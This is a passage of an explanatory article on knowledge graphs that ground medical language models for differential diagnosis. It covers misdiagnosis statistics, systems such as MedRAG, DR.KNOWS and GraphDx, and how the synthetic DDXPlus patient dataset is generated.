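# Diagnostic knowledge graphs for medical language models, and the evidence on misdiagnosis

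## Misdiagnosis, differential diagnosis and grounded language models

A diagnostic knowledge graph is a store of medical facts that links diseases to their symptoms and signs, and marks the features that distinguish similar diseases. Several research groups have attached such graphs to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and asked the combined system what a patient may have. They hope it will pick the right disease more often than a language model alone, and that doctors who use it will misdiagnose fewer people. Patient safety researchers have argued for years over what a diagnostic error is and how many people it hurts. Computer scientists mostly count how often a program names the right disease on a set of test cases, which is easily mistaken for a measure of diagnostic error or the harm it causes.

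### What counts as a misdiagnosis

In a widely used definition, the US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes a diagnostic error as a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem, or to pass that explanation on to the patient. The report's committee deliberately based the definition on what the patient ends up with rather than on whether the doctor was careless, so a patient can suffer an error even when the doctor follows every guideline. A doctor can also make a mistake without the patient suffering an error. If a radiologist passes a chest X-ray as normal and a family doctor spots the problem on the same image, the committee calls that a near miss, because the patient got the right explanation in time.

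An older definition, which the committee drew on, separates wrong, missed and late diagnoses. In lung cancer, for example, the diagnosis is wrong if a doctor first treats the patient for pneumonia, missed if nobody finds the cancer while the patient is alive, and late if a scan showed the tumour in March but nobody acted on it until September. The categories overlap in practice, since months spent treating the wrong disease also delay the right diagnosis.

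The National Academies set no fixed time after which a diagnosis counts as late. It can be minutes or hours for some emergencies and weeks or months for other conditions. A diagnosis that is too vague also counts as inaccurate, although the committee makes an exception for a working diagnosis that the doctor is still narrowing down. Many researchers treat "misdiagnosis" and "diagnostic error" as synonyms, and both terms concern a real patient. A program that picks the wrong disease for a test case has given an incorrect answer, which is much less serious than misdiagnosing a patient.

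### How many people misdiagnosis harms

The OECD's 2025 report *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, late or wrong. A 2026 hospital study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, cites error rates of 5–13% for outpatients and 5–23% for inpatients. Some of this variation is probably because the definition of diagnostic error is hard to apply to actual cases. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a study at a Swiss hospital, abandoned the definition for this reason and counted disagreements between diagnoses instead.

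Deaths and permanent disabilities are easier to agree on. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after a doctor misses a dangerous disease or diagnoses it late. The figure comes from a model rather than a direct count. The model starts with 15 diseases in three groups: vascular events such as stroke, infections such as sepsis, and cancers. The team took the number of new cases from a sample of 21.5 million hospital discharges and from cancer registries, then multiplied it by rates of error and harm from earlier research.

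For stroke the sum runs like this. About 952,000 Americans had a stroke each year, and clinical studies put the share with a missed or late diagnosis at 17.5%, which gives some 166,000 errors. The estimated share of all stroke patients who suffered serious harm linked to an error was 9.8%, or some 94,000 people. The team did the same for the other 14 diseases, used average error rates for the remaining diseases in each group, and reached 603,000 serious harms. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of all serious harms to the three groups, so the last step was a division:

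603,000 ÷ 0.758 ≈ 795,000

The total splits into roughly 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000.

The weakest input is the rate of harm per error. Most studies of missed diagnoses did not record what happened to the patients afterwards, so the team pooled five that did. These contained 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors, or 30.8%, and the team adjusted that rate for each disease with severity weights from malpractice claims. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) raise fair objections in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal. Two of the five studies asked physicians to recall errors, and physicians probably recall the bad ones. The main estimate also counts secondary diagnoses as well as the main reason for a hospital stay. Counting only the main diagnosis still gives 549,000 people a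 year, which they think is probably closer to the truth. They prefer to write that errors "contributed to" the harm, because without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of these patients would have died anyway.

The estimate covers only people who had a dangerous disease that a doctor missed or found late. It leaves out people treated for a disease they never had, and that omission matters as much as the estimate's size when judging a diagnostic program. Newman-Toker and colleagues warn that catching more disease by raising more false alarms should not count as better diagnosis. *MedRAG* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a system that joins a graph to a language model, cites the 795,000 figure in its opening lines. Yet one of its two test sets consists of patients with chronic pain, few of whom are likely to have had a stroke or sepsis.

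### Telling two diseases apart

A differential diagnosis is the ranked list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. A finding is any symptom, sign, test result or item of medical history. Doctors work through the list by looking for findings that fit one candidate but not another.

Lumbar canal stenosis and sciatica are hard to tell apart by leg pain alone, because both can send an older person to the doctor with a sore back and a painful leg. In stenosis, the spinal canal in the lower back has narrowed and squeezes the nerves inside it. The medical reference StatPearls and the Mayo Clinic describe sciatica as pain and tingling along the path of the sciatic nerve, from the lower back through the buttock and down the back of the leg. The usual cause is a slipped disc or an overgrowth of bone that presses on a nerve root.

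The effect of sitting is more useful for telling stenosis from sciatica. Sitting usually eases stenosis symptoms because bending the lower spine forward makes more room in the canal and improves blood flow to the nerve roots, according to *No drugs, more sex?*, a 2025 article on treating older patients without surgery. Sciatica often gets worse after sitting for a long time. Zhao and colleagues use this contrast to illustrate what their graph should contain.

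A likelihood ratio measures how much such a finding is worth. It is the frequency of the finding among people with the disease divided by its frequency among people without it. To use it, a doctor multiplies the odds of the disease before asking the question by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The 2023 review *Diagnosis Value of Patient Evaluation Components Applicable in Primary Care Settings* reports a likelihood ratio of 7.21 in favour of stenosis for patients who have no pain at all when seated, a stricter finding than pain relief. If the probability of stenosis was 50% beforehand, this finding raises it to 88%. If it was 10%, it rises only to 44%. The ratio is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.82 to 28.61, so the 88% could be anywhere from 65% to 97%. It also compares stenosis with other causes of low back pain in general, not with sciatica alone.

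Stenosis and sciatica can also occur together in one patient. The 2025 review *Lumbar Spinal Stenosis* notes that stenosis commonly presents with sciatica. The rule that relief from sitting means stenosis is useful but has many exceptions, and much of a diagnostic knowledge graph consists of rules like this.

### Language models, retrieval and graphs

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how words relate to one another and produces new text in response to a prompt. Suppose the prompt describes a 74-year-old woman whose leg hurts after a few minutes of walking and stops hurting when she sits down, and asks for the likely causes. The model will write a ranked list, perhaps with stenosis at the top. The list will read just as smoothly if it is wrong. *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, a review of the field by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025),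 uses the standard term "hallucination" for output that is plausible but false or unrelated to the input.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is one attempt at a remedy. Before the model answers, a search program fetches relevant material and adds it to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues write the procedure in two lines:

*d* = *R*(*q*, *D*, *E*)

*A* = *M*(*q*, *d*, *p*)

Here *q* is the description of the patient and *D* is a database of health records. The embedding model *E* turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search procedure *R* uses these lists to find the records *d* that most resemble the patient. The language model *M* then writes its answer *A* from the description, the records and an instruction *p*. For the woman of 74, the search might return three earlier patients whose legs also hurt when they walked, along with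 their diagnoses. Zhou and colleagues explain that one advantage of this method is that a hospital can update the database without retraining the model.

Retrieving patient records by similarity works less well when two diseases look alike. The three earlier patients may include two with stenosis and one with sciatica, and nothing in their records indicates that the effect of sitting on the pain helps distinguish the two conditions.

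A knowledge graph can supply that detail. It stores facts as nodes joined by named relations. In one example from the MedRAG paper, the relation "has symptom" joins "lumbar spondylosis" (wear of the lower spine) to "stiffness or pain in the lower back". That fact does little to distinguish one back complaint from another. A diagnostic knowledge graph also needs facts such as "lumbar canal stenosis, eased by, sitting" and "sciatica, worsened by, sitting", stored so that a program can retrieve both together.

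Grounding means making the model's answer depend on supplied facts that someone can check. Instead of answering only "probably stenosis", a grounded model would answer "probably stenosis, because her pain stops when she sits" and show the stored fact that supports this. A doctor can then look up the fact and ask the patient again about sitting. The answer can still be wrong, because the stored fact may be false or the patient unusual. The model may also have reached its answer some other way and attached the fact afterwards.

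Long before language models, expert systems stored links between diseases and findings in large tables. Specialists scored how strongly each finding suggested each disease and how often the disease produced it. A doctor entered the patient's findings from a fixed vocabulary, and the program added points for findings that fitted, subtracted points for expected findings that were absent, and ranked the diseases by score. DXplain, a program of this kind that researchers have since compared directly with language models, gives reasons for the diseases it lists. Anyone can follow the arithmetic in such a program from finding to score. A language model is far more convenient because it accepts an ordinary doctor's note, but it has no comparable calculation to check.

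### Two meanings of "specificity"

A test's specificity is the share of people without a disease who test negative. If 100 people do not have stenosis and a test wrongly flags 10 of them, its specificity is 90%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive.

Zhao and colleagues use "specificity" differently, to mean how fine the diagnostic label is. Their graph has broad categories of disease (L1), subcategories (L2) and named diseases (L3), and they report accuracy at each level under the heading of specificity. "Granularity" is a better name. It matters to patients because the National Academies count an overly vague diagnosis as inaccurate, but a gain in granularity does not show whether false alarms have changed.

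Six invented patients illustrate the difference. "Nerve-root disorder" stands for a subcategory that includes both diseases, and a patient counts as cleared of stenosis if the system does not name stenosis.

| Patient | True disease | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stenosis | Stenosis | Stenosis | Stenosis |
| 2 | Stenosis | Nerve-root disorder | Stenosis | Nerve-root disorder |
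| 3 | Sciatica | Stenosis | Stenosis | Nerve-root disorder |
| 4 | Sciatica | Nerve-root disorder | Sciatica | Nerve-root disorder |
| 5 | Sciatica | Nerve-root disorder | Sciatica | Nerve-root disorder |
| 6 | Sciatica | Nerve-root disorder | Sciatica | Nerve-root disorder |
| **Right named disease (L3)** | | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| **Correctly cleared of stenosis** | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

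B names the correct disease for five in six patients, compared with one in six for A. Like A, it wrongly diagnoses patient 3 with stenosis, so its statistical specificity is also 75%. C has a specificity of 100%, but its labels are as vague as A's. At the subcategory level, all three systems are correct for every patient.

### From a better answer to less harm

The case for diagnostic knowledge graphs as a protection against misdiagnosis rests on three claims:

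1. The graph improves the language model's answers.
2. Better answers improve clinicians' diagnoses.
3. Better diagnoses reduce harm to patients.

The claim about answers gets most of the attention, and researchers can test it with a file of cases and a computer. Automated scoring made up 66.8% of the evaluation methods that Zhou and colleagues found in studies of language models for diagnosis. Such scores do not settle the other claims. Zhao and colleagues, for example, write that their system outperforms others "in reducing misdiagnosis rates", but they measured how often its answers matched the diagnoses on file. They list testing in a working hospital as future work.

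Whether the program improves clinicians' diagnoses depends on what they would have done without it. A spine specialist already asks about sitting, but a junior doctor on a busy shift may not. The junior doctor could gain from the reminder, but could also accept a wrong answer that the program states confidently. Suppose a graph corrects the model's answer for 10 patients in 100, the doctor would have misdiagnosed five of those ten, and the doctor takes the advice each time. The program then prevents five misdiagnoses, minus any new ones it causes. If 30.8% of errors cause serious harm, which is a contested figure, preventing five would spare one or two people serious harm.

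The harm that a better diagnosis prevents varies greatly by disease. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite evidence linking a correct initial diagnosis of ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, to a roughly fivefold reduction in death or disability. Sciatica from a slipped disc can clear up with treatment within weeks or months, according to the Mayo Clinic, so a doctor who first mistakes it for stenosis may do little lasting damage. Even for the dangerous diseases, Newman-Toker and colleagues write that only studies that change how doctors work and then follow the patients can confirm how much of the harm is preventable.

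## How a graph of disease differences is built and given to a language model

A graph can improve a language model's answer only if it holds useful facts and a search program finds the ones relevant to the patient. For MedRAG, Zhao and colleagues build the graph once from a collection of patient records, then search it for each new patient.

### Building the graph

Beneath its categories, subcategories and named diseases, MedRAG's graph has a fourth layer (L4) that holds findings. An "is a" relation links each disease to its subcategory and each subcategory to its category. A "has manifestation of" relation links each disease to its findings. The layers take four steps to build:

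1. Merge the disease names. Doctors write the same diagnosis in many ways, so a clustering program groups names with similar meanings. The most common name in each group replaces the others. "Lumbar stenosis" and "spinal stenosis, lumbar" might both become "lumbar canal stenosis".
2. Group the diseases. A language model proposes topics that each cover several diseases, and these become the subcategories. It then groups the subcategories into broad categories, and a clustering program assigns each disease to its place.
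3. Attach findings from the records. A program splits the descriptions of past patients into short features, such as a symptom, the location of a pain or an activity the patient can no longer manage. Each feature becomes a node with a link to the disease.
4. Add distinguishing features. A language model receives each disease in turn, with a prompt that asks for the details that set it apart from similar diseases. Its answers become further nodes.

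Step 2 groups diseases by what they look like in a patient, not by what causes them, so Zhao and colleagues could not simply copy the World Health Organization's disease classification, ICD-11, although its layers gave them the idea. ICD-11 puts heart attacks and acid reflux in separate chapters, one for the circulation and one for digestion. A doctor needs to compare them when a patient has chest pain, so a diagnostic knowledge graph should keep them close together.

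Step 4 was included because the records alone did not contain enough information to distinguish similar diseases. For example, a clinic's notes might mention sitting for only a few patients with stenosis. The bottom layer therefore combines findings from real records with features written by a language model. MedRAG uses the record findings to work out which part of the graph fits the patient, then gives the language model the model-written features.

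### Finding the right part of the graph

When a new patient arrives, a program splits the description *q* into features *f*₁, *f*₂, … *f*ₙ. It uses the embedding model to measure how close each feature is in meaning to each record finding in the graph. For each feature, it selects the *m* closest findings and keeps those whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. These findings form a set *T* with at most *n* × *m* members.

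Next comes a vote. From each finding in *T*, the program follows the links upwards to the nearest subcategory and adds one vote to that subcategory's total:

χ(*t*, *s*) = 1 if *s* is the subcategory nearest to *t*, and 0 otherwise

*s*\* = arg maxₛ Σ χ(*t*, *s*), summed over every *t* in *T*

Here *t* is a matched finding, *s* is a subcategory and χ is the vote. "Arg max" selects the subcategory with the largest total, which is written *s*\*. "Nearest" means the fewest links away. A finding is usually two links from a subcategory, one from the finding to a disease and one from the disease to its subcategory. A finding as common as lower back pain could be two links from several subcategories, and the published formula has no rule for breaking such a tie.

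The program then goes back down the graph from the winner. It collects every disease in that subcategory, along with each disease's model-written features, into a set *K*:

*K* = all facts of the form (disease, has manifestation of, feature) for the diseases in *s*\*

A separate search fetches the records of similar past patients, as in ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. Everything meets in the final formula:

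*A* = *M*(*q*, *dᵣ*, *K*, *pₛ*)

As before, *M* is the language model, *q* the patient's description and *dᵣ* the similar records. The graph adds *K*, the set of distinguishing features, and the prompt *pₛ* now includes instructions for reasoning with them and a template for the reply. The answer *A* gives diagnoses, suggested treatments and, where information is missing, questions for the patient. Because the method works entirely through the prompt, a hospital could replace the backbone model without retraining anything.

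### Stenosis and sciatica from start to finish

In the earlier example of the 74-year-old woman, her doctor notes pain in the lower back and down the right leg, which starts after a few minutes of walking and stops when she sits. The graph might file stenosis and sciatica under "nerve-root disorder", and lumbar spondylosis under "spinal wear". With one match per feature and a threshold of 0.70, the search might then run as follows, using invented similarity scores.

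| Feature of the patient | Closest record finding | Similarity | Disease with that finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 74 | Cannot stand for long | 0.31 | Stenosis | None |
| Pain in the lower back | Pain in the lumbar region | 0.92 | Lumbar spondylosis | Spinal wear |
| Pain down the right leg | Pain spreading into the leg | 0.88 | Sciatica | Nerve-root disorder |
| Leg hurts after a few minutes of walking | Pain worsens while walking | 0.85 | Stenosis | Nerve-root disorder |
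| Pain stops when she sits | Pain is worse after sitting | 0.76 | Sciatica | Nerve-root disorder |

Nerve-root disorder wins by three votes to one. In the last row, the closest finding is the opposite of what the woman reported. Embedding models often give high similarity to two statements about the same thing even when they contradict each other. The mismatch does no harm here because sciatica and stenosis belong to the same subcategory, and the vote is only used to choose the subcategory.

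*K* now contains the facts that sitting eases stenosis and makes sciatica worse. The language model can therefore give the woman's relief from sitting as its reason for choosing stenosis. If the doctor's note had not mentioned sitting, *K* would still have shown that it was worth asking whether sitting made her feel better or worse.

However, the two facts include no number, such as a likelihood ratio, for how far the answer about sitting should shift the diagnosis. Every fact in *K* uses the same "has manifestation of" relation, whether the feature is nearly conclusive or only weak evidence. The language model has to estimate how strongly each feature supports a diagnosis from what it learned in training.

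### When the vote picks the wrong subcategory

Suppose the same woman sees a doctor who writes mostly about her back. The note lists lower back pain, morning stiffness and pain on bending, and ends with her leg pain on walking. The vote now goes three to one for spinal wear. *K* contains the features of lumbar spondylosis and its neighbours, but not stenosis or the contrast about sitting. The language model still has the full note and the similar records, so it may name stenosis anyway. But its prompt now includes accurate facts about the wrong diseases and instructions to reason with them.

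The rule makes this error fairly easy. Each matched finding counts the same, so lower back pain, which is not very distinctive, weighs as much as pain on walking. Zhao and colleagues do calculate how distinctive each finding is, but they use that score to choose follow-up questions, not to weight the votes. *K* also includes no features from the runner-up, so a vote of three to two produces the same *K* as a vote of five to nothing.

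Even a correct vote can leave out a relevant disease. Narrowed leg arteries, like stenosis, cause pain on walking that eases with rest, so doctors often have to tell the two conditions apart. If narrowed arteries are grouped under circulation in the graph, they never appear next to stenosis in *K*.

In one MedRAG ablation, Zhao and colleagues gave the model the features of a randomly chosen subcategory, and accuracy was lower than with the correct one. This is only partly reassuring about wrong votes, because a random subcategory will often be plainly irrelevant, such as headaches for a patient with a painful leg. A wrong vote selects a neighbouring subcategory whose features fit the patient fairly well, which is probably harder for the model to overrule.

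Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, search the graph for similar diseases instead of using fixed families. Their system first uses a trained model to pick the two most likely diseases. From each one, it follows links to the disease's symptoms, causes and risk factors, then to other diseases that share any of them, and then to the features of those diseases. It drops any of these other diseases to which the trained model gives a very low probability. Such a search could connect stenosis to narrowed leg arteries because both are linked to pain on walking. However, in simulated consultations with vague patients, the part of the graph that the system retrieved contained the true disease only 55.9% of the time, even in the best of four settings.

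### Ranking paths through a medical vocabulary

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, started from an existing graph. Their system, DR.KNOWS, searches the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), the US National Library of Medicine's collection of more than 180 medical vocabularies. The full collection has about 4.5 million concepts and 15 million relations, but Gao and colleagues used the concepts of one large vocabulary within it, SNOMED CT.

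Many of the links in such a collection don't help with diagnosis, so a physician on the team reviewed the 270 types of relation and kept 107. The physician kept "causative agent of", for example, and removed "inverse isa", which links a broad concept to a narrower one.

DR.KNOWS reads a hospital doctor's daily progress note, and the search runs like this:

1. A concept extractor finds the UMLS concepts in the note, such as fever, cough and sepsis.
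2. The program looks up the direct neighbours of each concept in the graph.
3. A graph neural network turns each concept into a list of numbers that reflects both its names and its neighbours. A weighting scheme plays down concepts like "recent", which seldom lead to a disease.
4. A second network scores each path by comparing it with the text of the note and with the other concepts found there.
5. The highest-scoring paths go one link further, and the search stops after two links.

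In the team's illustration, fever, cough and sepsis lead in two steps to "pneumonia and influenza" and to "respiratory distress syndrome". The program writes the best paths into the prompt as text, with arrows between the concepts. It then asks the language model for three diagnoses and the reasons for each.

DR.KNOWS trains its scoring networks on notes with known diagnoses, using paths that end at a correct diagnosis as good examples and paths that end elsewhere as bad ones. The networks can therefore learn to give some findings and relations more weight than others. MedRAG's vote can't learn such weights, but it needs no training, which suits a clinic with only a few hundred records.

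*K* lists the features of several similar diseases so the language model can compare them, while a path in DR.KNOWS runs from a finding to one disease. One path might connect leg pain to sciatica and another to stenosis, but neither has to mention sitting. UMLS paths are better suited to suggesting a disease the model might have missed than to distinguishing between two candidates it has already identified.

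Gao and colleagues show some ways this goes wrong. For one patient, a path led from "consulting with (procedure)" to "consultation-action", a true but useless connection. Another path for the same patient led from "drug allergy" to an allergy to a particular antihistamine, although the note recorded no known drug allergies, because the extractor had missed the "no". A third path correctly led to cirrhosis of the liver, but the language model left it out of its answer.

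Some of the same researchers later tried doing without the learned ranking. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LogosKG*, retrieve every concept within *k* links of the patient's findings, using repeated matrix multiplication:

*q*⁽ᵏ⁾ = *q*⁽⁰⁾ × (SUB × OBJ)ᵏ

In this formula, *q*⁽⁰⁾ is a row vector with a one for each concept in the patient's note and zeros elsewhere. SUB records which facts start from each concept, and OBJ records the concept where each fact ends. Each multiplication moves one link outwards, so the non-zero entries of *q*⁽ᵏ⁾ mark the concepts *k* links away.

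The program uses the graph only after the language model has made its first guesses. In one case, the model read a progress note and proposed asthma, kidney stones, high blood sugar, lactic acidosis and low blood volume. The program removed kidney stones and low blood volume because neither was within one link of the patient's findings. It then gave the model eleven other diseases from the graph, and the model picked diabetes. The reference diagnosis was newly discovered diabetes with ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication that was still missing from the final list.

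Such a filter can delete a correct diagnosis because the graph lacks the link. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and its size depends on the graph. In UMLS, most correct diagnoses lay within one or two links of the patient's findings. In PrimeKG, a graph that combines 20 biomedical databases, some were four or five links away. A one-link filter that works tolerably on UMLS would therefore remove too many correct diagnoses on PrimeKG. Allowing more links keeps more correct diagnoses but also lets more wrong ones through.

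### Where the facts come from

The builders of these systems have drawn on curated vocabularies, textbooks, hospital records and language models, and often on more than one of them.

Specialists maintain very broad vocabularies such as UMLS mainly to let computer systems share medical terms and records, rather than to tell diseases apart. Zhao and colleagues rejected UMLS because they found its classes ambiguous and its labels too coarse. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GraphDx*, add that it does not record how typical a symptom is of a disease or how useful a test would be. Won and colleagues argue that such breadth is a drawback because irrelevant facts interfere with the model's reasoning.

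Won and colleagues built their graph from a Korean textbook that prepares medical students for a clinical exam. The textbook contains 48 diagnostic schemas, which are decision trees for complaints such as chest pain, dizziness or back pain. Each schema lists the diseases to consider and the questions that separate them, so someone with clinical experience has already chosen the facts for how well they distinguish between diseases. The team translated the schemas and merged them into one graph, in which diseases that share a symptom link to the same symptom node. The graph has 338 diseases and 3,935 links, which is small enough for a specialist to read in full.

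The graph's drawback is its limited coverage, because the original system could never name a disease outside it, however clear the symptoms. Won and colleagues compared the graph with 20,672 emergency department visits that had a definite disease on file, and 26% of them involved diseases it did not contain. The team later added 190 of the missing diseases, but took their symptoms, causes and risk factors from patient profiles instead of a textbook. They also found that real patients often describe an illness differently from the textbook.

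Hospital records, by contrast, show how patients at a particular hospital talk and what its doctors write down, which is why MedRAG uses them for matching. But they contain little detail on any one disease. The chronic pain records behind one of MedRAG's graphs cover 551 patients and 33 diagnoses, an average of about 17 patients per diagnosis. Records also contain past misdiagnoses, which a graph built from them would repeat. If a doctor once recorded sciatica for a patient who really had stenosis, the graph would list "pain eased by sitting" as a finding of sciatica.

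Facts written by a language model take little work to produce and can cover any named disease. In GraphDx, a language model writes the whole graph. It receives one disease at a time and returns the important findings, the tests that could confirm each finding, and a grade for how often the finding occurs. The grades run from "++" for nearly all patients with the disease to "−−" for almost none. They add information that MedRAG's graph doesn't record, but they are not likelihood ratios, which also depend on how common the finding is in people without the disease. Lower back pain, for example, could be graded "++" for half a dozen spinal conditions and not help a doctor tell them apart. The grades also aren't linked to studies that a doctor could look up.

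A language model can also extract facts from published papers instead of writing them from memory. In *MedKGent*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a model over about 10 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and obtained nearly three million distinct facts. The model processed each abstract 50 times, and the program kept a fact only if it appeared in at least 60% of the runs. Each fact includes the identifiers of its source papers, so a reader can look them up.

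When a fact turns up again in a later paper, its confidence score rises:

new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − score from the new paper)

Scores of 0.7 and 0.9, for instance, combine to 0.97. The formula treats each paper as independent evidence, so an error that many papers repeat would also get a high score.

Two experts checked 2,767 of the extracted facts against their abstracts, and each judged more than 86% of them valid. By their judgement, the abstracts did not properly support up to one in seven of the facts, and even a correctly extracted fact can be wrong if the paper was wrong. A more basic limitation for diagnosis is that MedKGent recognises genes, diseases, chemicals, genetic variants, species and cell lines, but has no category for symptoms, so it has no natural place for the fact that sitting eases the symptoms of stenosis.

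### Can one language model's facts ground another?

In MedRAG, one language model writes the distinguishing features that a second then treats as facts. The two have probably learned from much of the same text, so if the first wrongly wrote that sitting eases sciatica, the second might well have learned the same error. Its answer would then agree with the graph, but this wouldn't be evidence that either was correct. Zhao and colleagues call the added features "external knowledge", but they are external only to the hospital's records.

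This objection applies to only part of MedRAG. A language model wrote everything in *K*, so the system's reason for choosing stenosis over sciatica relies on what that model wrote. The similar records in *dᵣ* and the findings that decide the vote come from the patient database, which at a hospital describes real patients.

GraphDx is a better test case because a model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote its whole graph. Tan and colleagues then gave the graph back to the same model for simulated consultations based on 200 medical exam cases. An automated grader scored each diagnosis out of ten, and a score of eight or more counted as a success. The success rate rose from 67.8% without the graph to 88.7% with it. Because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the graph itself, the improvement must have come from something other than new medical knowledge.

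Much of it seems to come from arithmetic. GraphDx does not just paste the graph into a prompt. It converts the grades into weights and computes a score for each disease:

*S*(*d*) = sum of *w*(*d*, *f*) over the findings present − λ × sum of *w*(*d*, *f*) over the findings absent

Here *w*(*d*, *f*) is the weight of finding *f* for disease *d*, and λ sets the penalty when an expected finding is missing. The old expert systems added and subtracted points in much the same way. The formula applies every weight and penalty, whereas a language model working through a long conversation can overlook a finding or fail to count a missing one against its leading diagnosis.

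Tan and colleagues took the system apart with a different model, Llama-3.3, on the same set of cases:

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 alone | 65.7% |
| With a graph summary that it improvises during the conversation | 71.5% |
| With the stored graph but no scoring formula | 77.5% |
| With the stored graph, the scoring formula and planned choice of tests | 88.3% |

The rise from 71.5% to 77.5% may partly reflect medical information that DeepSeek-V3 has and Llama-3.3 lacks, since DeepSeek-V3 wrote the stored graph and Llama-3.3 generated the summary on the fly. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far in taking the rise as proof that accurate stored knowledge is far superior to a model's memory. The largest gain, nearly 11 points, came with the scoring and planning, which added no medical facts.

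The list of diseases in the graph may also have helped by narrowing the choice of diagnoses. On a second set of cases, from hospital records, the graph raised DeepSeek-V3's average score by 1.67 points out of ten. The gain was about one point when Tan and colleagues tested only patients whose disease they had left out of the graph.

A model-written graph can improve a model's answers, even when both come from the same model. That doesn't make the graph good grounding, because grounding should let a doctor check an answer against something more reliable than the model, and this graph only lists the model's own beliefs. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the graph will lack whatever DeepSeek-V3 doesn't know, and that it may inherit biases or outdated facts. They write that any real use would need rigorous checking by people.

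The best reply to the objection is that a graph can be checked before it is used. A language model that reasons from memory generates its facts anew for each patient, so nobody can correct them in advance. With a graph, a spine specialist can read "sciatica, worsened by, sitting" once, confirm or fix it, and attach a reference or a likelihood ratio, and every later patient benefits from the correction. After such a review, it no longer matters much that a language model wrote the first draft.

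How convincing an expert review is depends on the size of the graph. At one minute per fact, a specialist could review the 3,935 links in the Korean textbook graph in about 66 hours. Reviewing the nearly three million facts in MedKGent would take about 50,000 hours, or around 25 years of full-time work, and Zhang and colleagues call a complete expert review infeasible. They instead had two language models grade a larger sample, using models other than the one that built the graph so that it would not grade its own output. The two models rated 85% and 88% of the sample valid, close to the experts' results. This is useful evidence, although different language models can share the same errors.

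Another option is to spread the review over doctors' daily work. In *DiagLink* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), physicians confirm, change or reject each suggested diagnosis, and their corrections update the graph for later patients. The system labels every item by source (patient, language model, graph or physician) and timestamps each change. Doctors would sensibly check the facts they use most first, but they would be less likely to notice a disease that is missing from the graph, because it never appears on the screen. If a busy doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, it could also be treated as an expert's opinion.

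The fact that a graph can be reviewed doesn't mean anyone has reviewed it. Tan and colleagues built theirs without manual annotation. Zhao and colleagues had doctors validate the scores for a small sample of MedRAG's finished reports, but they describe no clinical review of the features in *K*.

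## How the synthetic patients of DDXPlus are made and what a score on them means

Without a clinical review, the main evidence for MedRAG's graph is how often the system names the right disease on test cases. One of its two test sets comes from DDXPlus, a public collection of about 1.3 million simulated patients. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, built the collection with a colleague from the telemedicine company Dialogue and described it in *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022). A program generated every patient from a table of diseases and findings, so a score on DDXPlus depends partly on how that program works.

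### From a table of diseases to a patient

The table is a proprietary medical knowledge base that records how common each of 440 diseases is and how often it produces each finding. The team kept 49 diseases that can cause a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing. Together, these diseases are described by 110 symptoms and 113 items of medical history, such as smoking or an earlier illness. The records contain no X-rays or blood tests.

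The program makes a patient in four steps:

1. Draw a person, with an age and a sex.
2. Draw a disease. Diseases that are more common at that age and sex come up more often, within limits that the team set.
3. Draw the findings. For each finding that the knowledge base links to the disease, the program makes a random draw, using the probability for that disease, age and sex.
4. Add a differential diagnosis. A commercial rule-based system, a descendant of the old expert systems, works through the patient's findings and returns a list of possible diseases with a probability for each. If the patient's disease is not on the list, the team discards the patient.

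Suppose the program draws a 24-year-old man and then a spontaneous pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. If the knowledge base gave sharp chest pain a probability of 80% and breathlessness 70%, the program would use those probabilities to decide at random, and separately, whether he has each symptom. It would do the same for every other finding linked to the disease, and the results would be his record.

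Each patient's record is a list of codes. Most of the 223 findings are yes-or-no questions, and a few have several possible answers, such as where a pain is. Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the dataset in *DDxT* and needed only 436 distinct codes to describe every patient, including age and sex. To test a language model, researchers first have to turn the codes into sentences. These sentences are much tidier than a doctor's note, with no abbreviations, contradictions or vague dates.

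Keeping only 49 diseases makes the task easier, because a graph that covers all 49 can never lack the patient's disease. Won and colleagues' much larger graph lacked the diseases behind many real emergency visits. In a companion paper, *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022), the DDXPlus team asked a doctor to review their own model's output for 20 simulated patients. He found its questions helpful but couldn't definitively judge its diagnoses, because he would normally consider diseases beyond the 49.

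Each synthetic patient also has only one disease to diagnose. Real patients can have two at once, such as stenosis and sciatica, and then show findings from both.

### Findings that ignore one another

In step 3, the program draws most findings independently. Among patients with the same disease, age and sex, those with a fever are no more or less likely to have chills than those without. The exceptions are mainly follow-up details, such as the location of a pain, which the program draws only if the patient has the pain.

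In real patients, findings tend to occur together. A severe chest infection may cause fever, chills and exhaustion, while a mild one may cause none of them. A doctor who already knows about the fever therefore learns less from hearing about the chills.

The difference can be large. If all 49 diseases are equally likely at the start, the odds of any one of them are 1 to 48. Suppose a patient has ten findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of one disease. If the findings are independent, the ratios multiply:

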